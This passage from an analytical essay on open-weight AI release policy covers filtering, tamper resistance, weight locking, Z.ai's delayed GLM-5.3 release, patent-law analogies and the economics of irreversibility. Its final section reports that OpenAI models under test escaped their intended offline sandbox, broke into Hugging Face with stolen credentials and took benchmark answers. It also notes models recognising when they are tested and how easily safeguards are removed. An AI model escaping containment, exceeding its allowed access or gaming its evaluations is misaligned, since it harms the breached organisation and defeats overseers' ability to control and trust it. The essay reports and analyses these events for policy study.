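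Other developers have had mixed results. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons by a third without harming its useful abilities. But OpenAI researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight models their company released that month. Developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why results differ. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effects of filtering last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a narrow topic or tries to shape a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests. One possible reason is that a model can reconstruct a narrow topic from related material in its training data.

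The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous material if somebody supplies it, for instance through a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. The attacker has to find the right documents first, and a beginner may not know what to look for. Filtering therefore probably hinders beginners much more than a state laboratory, which has its own experts and library.

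Filtering training data also suits biology better than hacking. A model has to understand how software fails in order to repair it, so removing what attackers need would also remove much of what programmers need. And filtering the text a model is trained on can't stop it from learning by practice, which is how GLM-5.3 got better at writing exploits, so the developer would have to leave out some of the practice too.

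A developer might instead confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model and leave that part out of the public release. Vaccine researchers could then use the complete version under supervision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent work on this approach, but so far researchers have demonstrated it only on a small scale.

### Training a model to resist changes

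Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, and adjusts the weights so that the attacker makes slow progress. The aim is to make altering the model take almost as much work as training a new one. Nobody expects this to stop an attacker with unlimited time and data.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to the test, sometimes just a different random seed, could make a previously successful defence fail. A developer tends to test against the attacks it thought of during training, so a good score mainly shows that the defence works against those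 attacks. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in August 2025 that attackers could undo current methods in minutes.

"Unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, has similar problems. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it hides knowledge more than it removes it. Even complete deletion might achieve little in a capable model, because a user could supply the missing facts in the prompt, as with a filtered model.

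A weak safeguard still prevents accidents and deters people who don't try very hard. But one skilled person can remove it and publish the altered model for anyone to download. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result. Many people are willing to share, as the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show.

### Keys, locked hardware and expiry dates

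A developer that wants to be able to disable a model after releasing it would have to publish weights that can't be used without its permission. It could encrypt the file so that only approved processors can decrypt it, and only with a key from the developer's server. Tse and colleagues consider such methods promising in concept, but nobody has demonstrated them on a leading model.

Encrypting the weights would limit misuse only if they never left the processor in readable form, because a single decrypted copy could spread like any other file. The developer would also have to encrypt them before the first release and trust everyone who had handled the unencrypted version.

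The processors would also have to protect their secrets from their owners, who can take them apart with as much time as they need. This is harder than protecting a customer's data in a cloud company's guarded data center. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. Chip makers may improve their designs, but a popular model would give many people a reason to keep trying to extract the keys, and only one of them would have to succeed.

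Finally, the keys would have to be temporary. If a machine needs a key only once, the developer can refuse new users but cannot cut off existing ones. If the machine must renew its key every month, the developer can end access within a month by refusing to renew it. An expiry date would work the same way, since it is the day on which renewals stop. Without locked hardware, users could ignore an expiry date in a licence or remove a date check from the software.

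Even a perfect lock would not prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the locked model's answers. It also would not affect models that the same company or its competitors had already published without a lock.

Such weights would no longer be open in the usual sense, because anyone could download the file but nobody could run it without permission. They would be a closed model that runs on the customer's own hardware. This could still be useful to a hospital that wants to keep patient records in its building. But researchers could not freely examine the weights, and every user would depend on the developer to stay in business and keep issuing keys. A government could also order the developer to stop issuing them. If Fable 5 had worked this way, the June order would probably have disabled it in customers' own data centres too.

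A simpler option is to let only approved people download ordinary weights. This resembles the agreements that give patent offices access to India's library of remedies, except that each approved user gets a complete copy of the weights. LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began offering it this way.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks, because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before.

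Selected security partners were to test GLM-5.3 first, in controlled settings. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.ai initially reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for these partners and other verified users. While Z.ai withheld the weights, paying customers could already use the model on the company's servers. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API.

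The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Some accounts give 4 September, but the German trade site KIberblick and China's 凤凰网 both reported the release on 29 August, so the wait was two weeks, not three.

The delay gave Z.ai a last chance to find faults while it could still fix them for everyone, or to decide not to publish. It may have been unlikely to cancel, since it had announced an approximate release date before it finished testing. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so a company that runs its own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, judged a month after the release that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards.

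Defenders also got a two-week head start, which is not long to check and repair the more than 2,000 flaws in Z.ai's register. According to Axios, Z.ai also offered on the day of the announcement to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The scanning may help more than the delay did, because it can continue after the release.

A developer also cannot learn from a trial on its own servers what people will do with the weights. Z.ai could watch its subscribers, but they could not retrain the model in private. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was a better test. The company published four versions of increasing size over about nine months, so it could see what people did with the smaller weights before it released the largest. Few companies would wait that long now, because a competitor might publish a better model within three months.

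Outsiders cannot tell how much Z.ai learned. Its model card, the description published with the weights, gives scores for sixteen tests of ability but none for how well the safeguards hold. KIberblick also concluded that nobody outside the company could judge what the delay had achieved.

The licence gives Z.ai a small amount of control over how the model is used. A company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it sells access to GLM-5.3, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Z.ai could use the review to make the largest cloud companies screen their customers' requests. The condition does not apply to smaller hosts or to people who run the model for themselves. It also does not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, which Z.ai had released a day earlier under the MIT License.

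### What risk frameworks ask before an open release

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that most leading developers' safety policies consist of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, usually for help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the company must apply safeguards that it chose in advance. It might restrict the model to verified users, which is impossible once the weights are public. The British and American governments have recognised that withholding the weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear rule for when to withhold them.

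Tse and colleagues try to adapt these policies to open weights. They present Z.ai's GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, and three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, so the framework partly defends the company's own conduct. But the framework's requirements are stricter than anything Z.ai has shown it did.

The most important demand is that developers test the worst version of a model that a well-equipped attacker could make, not only the version they plan to publish. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, by training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Zhang reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, then OpenAI's best closed model, on one set of questions about practical laboratory work. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could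 already do in biology, and went ahead.

That decision relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues recommend light checks for models much less capable than the best closed models, and outside audits and the most intensive testing for models more capable than them. GLM-5.3 would be hard to place because, by Z.ai's figures, it was slightly better than the best closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

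Marginal risk can also be misleading when each developer compares its model with the previous release. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, no single increase looks alarming, but the total increase is 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They do not say which developer should stop if the total is too high, and each could fairly say that its own model added only 5%.

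After testing, the developer assigns the model to one of three zones. A green model can be released in full, a yellow one needs a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished. The limits should be stricter for open weights than for a closed model with the same abilities, but Tse and colleagues give no figures for them. They ask for an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely attackers, the settings in which people will use it and how well society could cope. This leaves a lot of discretion to a company that may be keen to publish.

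A model is green, though, only if the risk is acceptable even from versions whose safeguards someone has removed. A staged release that ends with anyone able to download the weights should therefore meet that standard by its last day. If GLM-5.3 was yellow on 14 August, two weeks of work on its safeguards could not have made it green, because the standard applies to the model without them. That would have required either evidence that the altered model was less dangerous than Z.ai had feared, or better defences elsewhere.

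Zhang adds that developers should specify the attacker before they test. A model that cannot help a beginner with a laptop and a weekend might still help a funded team with a laboratory and a year. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Similarly, medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial so that they cannot switch to a more convenient question after seeing the results.

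The computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release the model and restrict it later, but a developer of open weights with the same test result could not restrict its model after release. If the open model later turned out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues could recommend only that hosts, defenders and everyone else adapt to it.

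## Where does the comparison with patent novelty hold, and where does it fail?

Z.ai could have cancelled the open release of GLM-5.3 at any time before 28 August 2026, but not afterwards. An inventor who publishes before applying for a European patent usually loses the chance of one just as abruptly. The resemblance suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Nobody can unmake a disclosure.
2. A disclosure ends everyone's power to exclude others from what it discloses.
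3. Releasing a model's weights is a disclosure.
4. Therefore, releasing a model's weights ends everyone's control over the model for good.

The conclusion is nearly true of popular models, but the argument does not prove it, because "disclosure" and "control" mean different things in patent law and in AI.

### Testing the argument

Once something has been published, the fact that it was published can't be changed. That is enough for a patent examiner, who looks only at what was public before a fixed date. People who worry about a model want to know whether anyone can run it today, which also depends on what has happened since the release.

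Even in patent law, a disclosure at most prevents people from getting a valid patent on the same thing later. It does not end everyone's power to exclude others, because every patent is itself a publication. The patent office printed Das and Cohly's method in full in March 1995, yet for the next three years the patent's owners formally kept the right to stop others from using it.

An inventor who publishes loses the chance to get a patent, whereas a developer that releases weights loses practical control but may keep its legal rights. After LLaMA leaked, Meta could still send takedown notices to sites that hosted the files, but it could not disable anyone's copy. After the patent office cancelled the turmeric patent, its owners could still have easily found an American clinic that advertised turmeric dressings, but they no longer had a valid claim to sue over.

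Releasing weights is also an unusual kind of disclosure, because someone who downloads Ergo gets a working tool but learns little from looking at the numbers. Doctors who read the 1953 article, by contrast, learned how to treat a wound. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in a law review article on AI openness, treat computing power, data, source code and weights as separate components of an AI system. A developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and methods secret, so others can use the model without learning how it was made.

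### Where the comparison holds

In both cases, one party can make something public without the consent of others it affects. Peter Foldi's thesis counted against Leo Hall's patent claims, although Hall had no say in whether Freiburg University put it in the catalogue. Somebody posted LLaMA as a torrent without Meta's permission. If five companies have equally capable models and one publishes its weights, everybody can get that level of capability, however careful the other four are.

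Withdrawing a publication also does not undo it. Klopfenstein and Brent's poster on soy fibre still counted as prior art after they took it down, and WizardLM-2 stayed in circulation after Microsoft's researchers removed it. Disclosure is harder to remedy for weights than for inventions, since a developer whose weights leak has nothing like the American grace period.

The permanence has different causes, however. For publications, the cause is a legal rule, which legislators can change. Congress rewrote the definition of prior art with effect from 2013, and it could give inventors a five-year grace period. Copies of weights persist because many people have them on disks that nobody else controls, and Congress cannot change that by amending a definition.

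### Where the comparison fails

A publication keeps its legal status even if every copy is lost, whereas using a model requires a surviving copy, suitable hardware and some skill. Suppose a small laboratory posts a model for designing proteins, along with a page explaining how it works, and both disappear when the laboratory closes. If nobody saved the model, nobody can use it, but the page still counts against later patents, provided someone can prove what it contained.

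A patent application can count as prior art from a date before the public could read it. The US patent office's consultation paper *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the current rule, under which an application, once published by the office, can count against another inventor's later one from its filing date. Model weights are different, because outsiders cannot do anything with them until they have the file.

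Prior art also has no effect until someone finds it and argues from it. CSIR had to hire lawyers and persuade an examiner before the 1953 article counted against the turmeric patent. People can use GLM-5.2 to write code without having to persuade an official first.

The content of a text is fixed at its date. A follow-up to the 1953 article in 1960, with better doses, would have been a separate disclosure with its own date. An old text can gain influence when an examiner combines it with newer ones to show that a claim is obvious, but the combination counts only against applications that come after the newest text. A model itself can be improved. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and other people can apply many of these to weights they have downloaded. Z.ai used such techniques to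 turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

An old article can defeat a patent on a treatment even if the treatment does not work. If the article discloses every element of a claim, the patent office also presumes that what the article describes is operable, and the applicant has to show otherwise. A model's dangerous capability, by contrast, matters only if it is real. Releasing a model does not help a would-be poisoner if the detailed recipe it gives him fails.

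There is no agreed presumption about whether a model's dangerous answers work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. The precaution was sensible, but it is not evidence that the models could give such help. A patent examiner can cite a 1953 article without testing turmeric on anyone, whereas a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model can do.

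Novelty is also absolute, while a model's place at the capability frontier depends on what other models can do. An invention is either new on the relevant date or not, and a better article on turmeric would not weaken the 1953 article as prior art. GLM-5.2 lost its place at the open-weight frontier within three months, although its abilities had not changed.

The most important difference is whether access for everyone is a good outcome. When the patent office cancelled the turmeric patent, everyone was free to use turmeric in the way the patent had covered, which is what CSIR wanted. If a model can write working exploits, many people fear that everyone will be able to use it. Patent law keeps one owner from taking something the public already has, whereas restrictions on dangerous models keep something from the public. One can therefore consistently support the turmeric decision and oppose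 the release of GLM-5.3. The turmeric case is a better guide to harmless capabilities, such as translating recipes, where permanent access for everyone is mostly good.

### Are posted weights a publication?

Open weights can also matter directly in patent cases, since a company accused of infringement might point to a model that was already public. Part of any open-weight release is clearly a publication. Ergo's download page, for example, describes the model in writing, and that description would be prior art against a company that later tried to patent something on the page.

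The page would easily pass the courts' accessibility test. Klarquist's *Prior art*, a law firm's digest of American cases, describes a 2014 decision about a message on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The message counted as a printed publication even though no index listed it and nobody could search for it. The groups were organised by subject, and six people had replied. In a 2019 case, the Federal Circuit agreed that a document is not accessible if only its creators know how to find it. People can find Ergo by typing its name into a search engine.

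It is less clear that the weights themselves are a printed publication, because the statute requires the publication to describe the invention and a table of billions of numbers describes little. Public use also defeats novelty, and since 2013 so does anything "otherwise available to the public", which fits a downloadable model better. The category matters because re-examination, the cheap procedure that CSIR used, is limited to patents and printed publications, so a challenger who relied on the weights alone might have to go to court.

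Whether a skilled reader can learn enough from the file to defeat a later patent claim depends on what the claim covers. An engineer who opens Ergo's files can count the layers, measure the tables of weights and see how precisely each number is stored. If another company applied in 2028 to patent a model with the same arrangement of layers, Ergo would probably anticipate the claim. A claim to the training method would be much harder to defeat with the weights, because they contain few traces of how Amazon chose and ordered its training data.

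### A plastic that nobody else could make

The closest ruling on this point concerns Mitsui Chemicals' European patent on a material for sealing solar cells. A rival, Borealis, opposed the patent and cited ENGAGE 8400, a polymer that was on sale before Mitsui applied. The manufacturer had not revealed how it made the polymer, and nobody else could make exactly the same one.

Mitsui argued that the polymer therefore did not count as prior art. It relied on a 1992 opinion in which the EPO's highest tribunal said that a product's composition becomes prior art when a skilled person can analyse and reproduce it. Mitsui added that whoever first publishes a way of making such a product deserves a patent as a reward. This resembles Das's point about incentives, since in both cases the inventor contributes something useful about a product people can already buy.

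The same tribunal, the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal, rejected the argument in *G 0001/23* on 2 July 2025. If a chemist could use only materials she knew how to make, she would also need to make their ingredients, and the ingredients of those, back to the chemical elements, which she would have to take from nature. If products that nobody can reproduce did not count as prior art, no material would count, and the prior art would be "an empty set". The Board concluded that buying the product again is enough to count as reproducing it.

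Anything a skilled person could have learned by analysing the product is therefore also prior art, even if nobody analysed it. The Board compared this to a library book that nobody has borrowed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Canadian courts likewise hold that a library book on an open shelf can invalidate a patent whether or not anyone has read it.

An open-weight model is very similar to Mitsui's example. Anyone can download Ergo and examine it, but nobody outside Amazon could repeat the training and get the same weights. Under Mitsui's argument, Ergo might not have been prior art, but after the ruling it probably is. The Board was discussing physical products, so a later tribunal would have to extend its reasoning to files. That should not be difficult, because the European Patent Convention counts everything made available to the public in any way as prior art, and a file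 is easier to obtain again than a plastic.

Mitsui also objected that a product can change or disappear from the market. The Board answered that this makes it harder to prove what the product was like but does not change the product's legal status, and that each new version is a separate disclosure. It cited an earlier case in which something online only very briefly still counted. The EPO's *Press Communiqué of 2 July 2025 concerning decision G 1/23 (“Solar cell”)* (2025) explains that the technical teaching people could have derived from a product "could not disappear retrospectively".

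Under this reasoning, an open-weight model would remain prior art even if people deleted every copy. A closed model would also remain prior art, but only for what its users could have discovered. The Board repeated an older principle that distinguishes what is "made available" from what "remains hidden". For example, someone using Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers could see its answers but not how many layers it has.

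A product can be prior art without making everything based on it obvious. The Board's example was Coca-Cola, whose recipe is secret. Adding lemon juice to make the drink less sweet is not inventive just because nobody else can reproduce the original taste. Achieving that taste without sugar or caffeine is probably an unsolved problem, and solving it might well deserve a patent. Similarly, connecting Ergo to a calculator would presumably be obvious, but making a model that performed as well with a tenth of the weights might not be.

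Most of the fifteen outside submissions to the Board agreed that a commercially available product must count as prior art. AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists, was the notable exception. Opponents of patents have begun to use the ruling. Tufty the Cat (2025), a patent law blog, describes an appeal in which an opponent argued that a later claim was not new because two resins were already on sale.

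The Board did not decide how much effort a skilled person must be willing to put into the analysis. A property that any laboratory can measure in an hour clearly counts, but one that would take years and a great deal of money to measure may not. This uncertainty matters more for language models than for plastics, because asking a model a question is also a way of analysing it.

### Does a model disclose every answer it could give?

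Suppose a model could have explained a new treatment before anyone applied to patent it, but nobody asked. Bloomberg Law's *Feeding and Generating AI Creates Patent Application Challenges* considers a similar problem, in which someone gives an AI tool information and the developer trains the model on it. The information may become public as soon as the tool has it, or only when the tool includes it in an answer that reaches the public. DLA Piper also regards the point at which it becomes public as uncertain in Canada.

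Internet and Technology Law's *AI as Prior Art* argues that a public model can make an invention obvious. A company that expects patent lawsuits would save a copy of the model and appoint someone to testify that nobody had altered it. After a lawsuit began, the company's expert would give the saved model a problem from an older document and compare its answer with the patent's claims. A jury might find this more convincing than a combination of six or seven documents, because the expert would need only the model and the older document. The company could also train a model on its own field in advance and publish it to create prior art.

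This would be much easier with open weights. If Hugging Face recorded a file's hash in June 2026 and a file in court has the same hash, the files are almost certainly identical. An expert would still have to run the saved model offline, since a model with a search tool might find the patent. By contrast, OpenAI switched off text-davinci-003 in 2024, so an expert outside the company can no longer query it.

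The wording of the question matters as well. Das and Cohly said they wanted "a simple and economical solution to the problem of chronic ulcers". An expert could fairly put that problem to a model if an older document had posed it. Asking whether turmeric powder helps surgical wounds would be unfair, because the question already contains most of the invention. Judges are used to this kind of unfairness, since people often use the patent itself as a guide when combining old documents.

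Randomness adds a newer difficulty, because language models usually choose each word partly by chance and can answer the same question differently each time. *AI as Prior Art* contrasts a model that gives an answer matching the claim nine times out of ten with one that needs 20,000 attempts. With the second model, a chemist who asked ten times would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing the answer. A lawyer with a script could ask a million times, collect about fifty matching answers and show the court the best one. A fixed random seed would make the demonstration repeatable, but the lawyer could still choose a seed that gave a matching answer.

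An answer cannot count as disclosed merely because a model could produce it. A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so unless the software excludes unlikely words, the model could output any text. If every possible output counted as a disclosure, a single published model would anticipate every patent claim anyone could write. Mitsui's rule would have had the opposite effect, leaving nothing in the prior art.

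A sensible test would be whether a skilled person would probably have got the invention from the model before the relevant date, using ordinary questions and a reasonable number of attempts. That person would also have needed to recognise the right answer. If it was the only right answer among 20,000, finding it would have taken about as much research as making the invention. Crouch (2024) compares this to patents that claim a large group of things, many of which do not work. The law does not allow such claims because they leave too much of the research to other people.

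Even if courts accept models as prior art, they may not be very useful in cases like the turmeric one. GLM-5.2 would probably mention turmeric if someone asked about traditional remedies for wounds, but only because its training texts do, so a challenger would do better to cite those texts. A model adds most when no document contains the answer, but that is also when the patent's owner can most easily argue that nobody would have asked the right question or believed the reply.

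### The patent office's consultation

On 30 April 2024, the USPTO asked the public for views on AI and prior art. Its questions about prior art concern the text that models produce more than the models themselves. It asked whether a disclosure needs a human author to count as prior art, and whether text that no person has checked should still be presumed to describe something operable. It also asked whether the volume of such text could make relevant documents too hard to find or become an unfair barrier to patents.

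Sterne Kessler's *Top 5 potential implications of AI generated prior art on patent law* (2024) describes the website All Prior Art, which rewords published patent claims to generate millions of new versions. Some will describe real inventions by chance. It would be odd if one of these chance descriptions could block a patent as effectively as the 1953 article, whose authors had studied how wounds heal. But judging a document by its author's effort would be a big change, since an inventor's own abandoned guess can already count as prior art. Requiring that a document give workable instructions and be truly accessible would exclude much of the worst material without a special rule for AI.

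In an earlier consultation in 2019, most respondents thought that AI raised no special problems for prior art. The 2024 paper announced no policy. By April 2026, USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* listed guidance on subjects such as who can be the inventor when someone uses AI, but none on AI and prior art. The office has, however, started using AI to search for prior art. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), a pilot programme that began in October 2025 sends applicants AI-generated search results before an examiner considers their application. A search like this might have found the 1953 article before the office granted the turmeric patent, if it had covered Indian medical journals.

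The consultation also asked how AI changes what a person of ordinary skill can do, and models may affect patents more in this way than as prior art. If chemists routinely use a model to suggest compounds, more compounds become obvious, even if no document mentions them and nobody treats the model as a disclosure. AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions* describes the association's view that the hypothetical skilled person would use AI only where people would expect an average person in the field to use it. The office's November 2025 guidance on inventorship did not change the official standard.

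A model affects the level of ordinary skill only if people can use it, so its effect can end when they lose access. Suppose a company filed a patent application on 20 June 2026, while Anthropic had Fable 5 switched off. An answer from Fable 5 that a user had posted online on 11 June could still count against the application. A chemist could not have used Fable 5 on the filing date, but she could have used GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had published its weights four days earlier.

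## Does irreversibility argue against releasing weights?

People could still use GLM-5.2 in late June 2026 because nobody could switch it off, which is also the main reason to worry about it. But people do irreversible things all the time, and are often right to. Printing the turmeric article in 1953 was irreversible too. Economists have worked out how much irreversibility should count in a decision, and when it should not count at all.

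### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. A government that waits a year can still build, but once it builds, it cannot get the wilderness back. If it expects to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, often shortened to option value. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is something to learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

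An invented example shows the size of the effect. A developer must decide whether to publish a finished model's weights. The model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does damage of 150 in the second period. At the end of the first period, the developer finds out whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
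|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way back | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait one period, publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Publish now, withdraw if dangerous | 20 | 10 | 19 |

A developer who waits gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the damage, so waiting beats publishing by 9 to 5. A release that the developer could take back would be worth much more than either. Open weights can't be taken back, but a closed model comes close to being such a release if its developer notices the danger before the harm is done.

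A developer that ignored the chance to learn would wrongly publish now. It would reason that publishing later brings a benefit of 10 and expected damage of 15, so if it didn't publish now, it never would. Waiting would then appear to be worth 0, less than the 5 from publishing now. Waiting is really worth 9, and the option value is the difference between that and the developer's figure of 0. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax that would correct such a decision. With a tax of 9, publishing now is worth −4, so the developer waits.

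Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. They did not argue that people should always wait. If the chance of danger in the example were 5%, publishing now would be worth 12.5 and waiting would be worth 9.5. The two would be worth the same at a chance of about 7%.

Waiting is also useless if we learn nothing by it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives with or without development from information that only development can provide. A biologist can study the plants on a piece of land without anyone building on it. But an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, and this strengthens the case for a small amount of drilling.

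Weights involve both kinds of information. A developer can test in its own laboratory whether a model writes exploits, but not what thousands of strangers will do with the weights. Laboratory tests are also getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may escape notice. If the tests in the example missed half of all dangerous models, the developer would publish some of them even after waiting, and waiting would be worth only 2, less than publishing at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than about 71% of dangerous models.

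### If a rival publishes anyway

The example so far assumes that if a developer holds back a dangerous model, no one else will publish an equally dangerous one. But another company may do so in the second period. The public would then get a benefit of 10 and damage of 150, a net loss of 140, and the first developer's restraint would have achieved nothing.

If the chance that a rival publishes is q, waiting is worth 9 minus 14q, because the loss of 140 occurs only in the 10% of cases where the model is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 5, so waiting is better only when q is below about 0.29. If a rival is certain to publish, waiting is worth −5, which is 10 less than publishing now. That difference is the first period's benefit, which the developer gives up without avoiding the loss.

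So the value of restraint depends heavily on how far a model is ahead of those anyone can already download. If it is only slightly better, q over half a year must be high. q is probably much lower for a model that matches the best closed models, which are a few months ahead of open weights on hacking.

A developer can reduce the losses from waiting by selling access to the model on its own servers in the meantime, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. If closed access provides half the benefit of open weights, waiting is worth 14 − 14q and is the better choice when q is below about 0.64. This is a good argument for staged releases, though each stage has to last long enough for the developer to learn something from it.

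### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

A developer may also misjudge the danger, and this problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the step happens if a single member thinks it is worthwhile. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and is more likely than the others to have overestimated the benefits.

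Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that each company able to make one has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With one company, the chance of a harmful release is 10%. With five companies that judge independently, it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%, even if none of them is reckless. Özcan and colleagues write that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish, while another can publish a similar one after hardly any testing.

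The curse also raises q. In the example, waiting makes sense for a developer with four rivals only if each rival has less than about an 8% chance of publishing an equally dangerous model. Most developers would find it hard to believe the chance is that low. Each may then publish because it expects the others to, although all five would prefer that everyone waited. An agreement or law that binds all of them can therefore be useful even when one company's restraint is pointless.

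Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that a member of such a group should defer to what the group would decide. In practice, a developer could treat its rivals' restraint as evidence that publishing is dangerous. If four competent companies have looked at similar test results and decided not to publish, the fifth should ask what it has missed. But American companies also keep their weights private because they sell access to their models, so their restraint is weak evidence.

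Real companies' errors are not independent either. The companies run many of the same tests and read one another's reports, which makes the curse weaker than the percentages suggest. But they also all gain customers and attention from a release, which biases their judgement towards releasing and makes the curse stronger.

The same arithmetic counts against restriction when any one of several people can forbid something. If five officials could each block a harmless release, the most pessimistic one would decide. A good procedure would require some agreement before anyone could publish a model that might be dangerous or block its release.

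### The case for caution

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, makes no specific policy recommendations, though it is often cited in support of caution. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

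Irreversibility favours caution about releasing weights, because a developer can't take back published weights, while a government can repeal a bad rule. The difference is one of degree, since rules create offices and interest groups that resist repeal.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, draw a firmer conclusion. They propose that the openness of a release should depend on how much safety the developer has demonstrated. More capable models could be published, but only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen a widespread catastrophe from open weights, but that this was not evidence of safety because the models were still improving.

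They see value in openness. They cite a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run, and suggest that open weights may bring similar gains. They also want rules to distinguish between models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025, the largest were about 400 times the size of the smallest, and few people would want a safety review for a tiny model.

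OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more urgent case in *The Defender's Window* on 17 August 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He wrote that the next open-weight release "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that his post links to GLM-5.3.

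Brockman urged companies to use the weeks before the release to repair their systems with AI, but did not ask for a ban. He gave his own website as an example. ChatGPT took about fifteen minutes to find thirteen weaknesses in it, including settings that let other people forge emails from him, and another hour to fix them. He has an obvious interest in selling this service, though he added that competitors' tools would also work.

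His argument gives a second reason to wait, which is that defenders can use the time to reduce the damage the model will do, even if nobody learns anything about it. In the example, suppose that one period of repairs would cut the damage from 150 to 75. Waiting is then worth 9 minus 6.5q, and is the better choice whenever q is below about 0.62. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even when a rival will probably publish, but only if hospitals, small companies and others use the extra months to make repairs, since otherwise the damage stays at 150.

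### The break-in at Hugging Face

Five weeks before Brockman's post, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The investigation that followed gave supporters of open weights their best example.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that it had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype, on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. It had reduced the models' refusals to measure their maximum capabilities.

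The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched programming packages for them. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers. Using stolen credentials and further flaws, they broke into the company's servers and took them from its production database.

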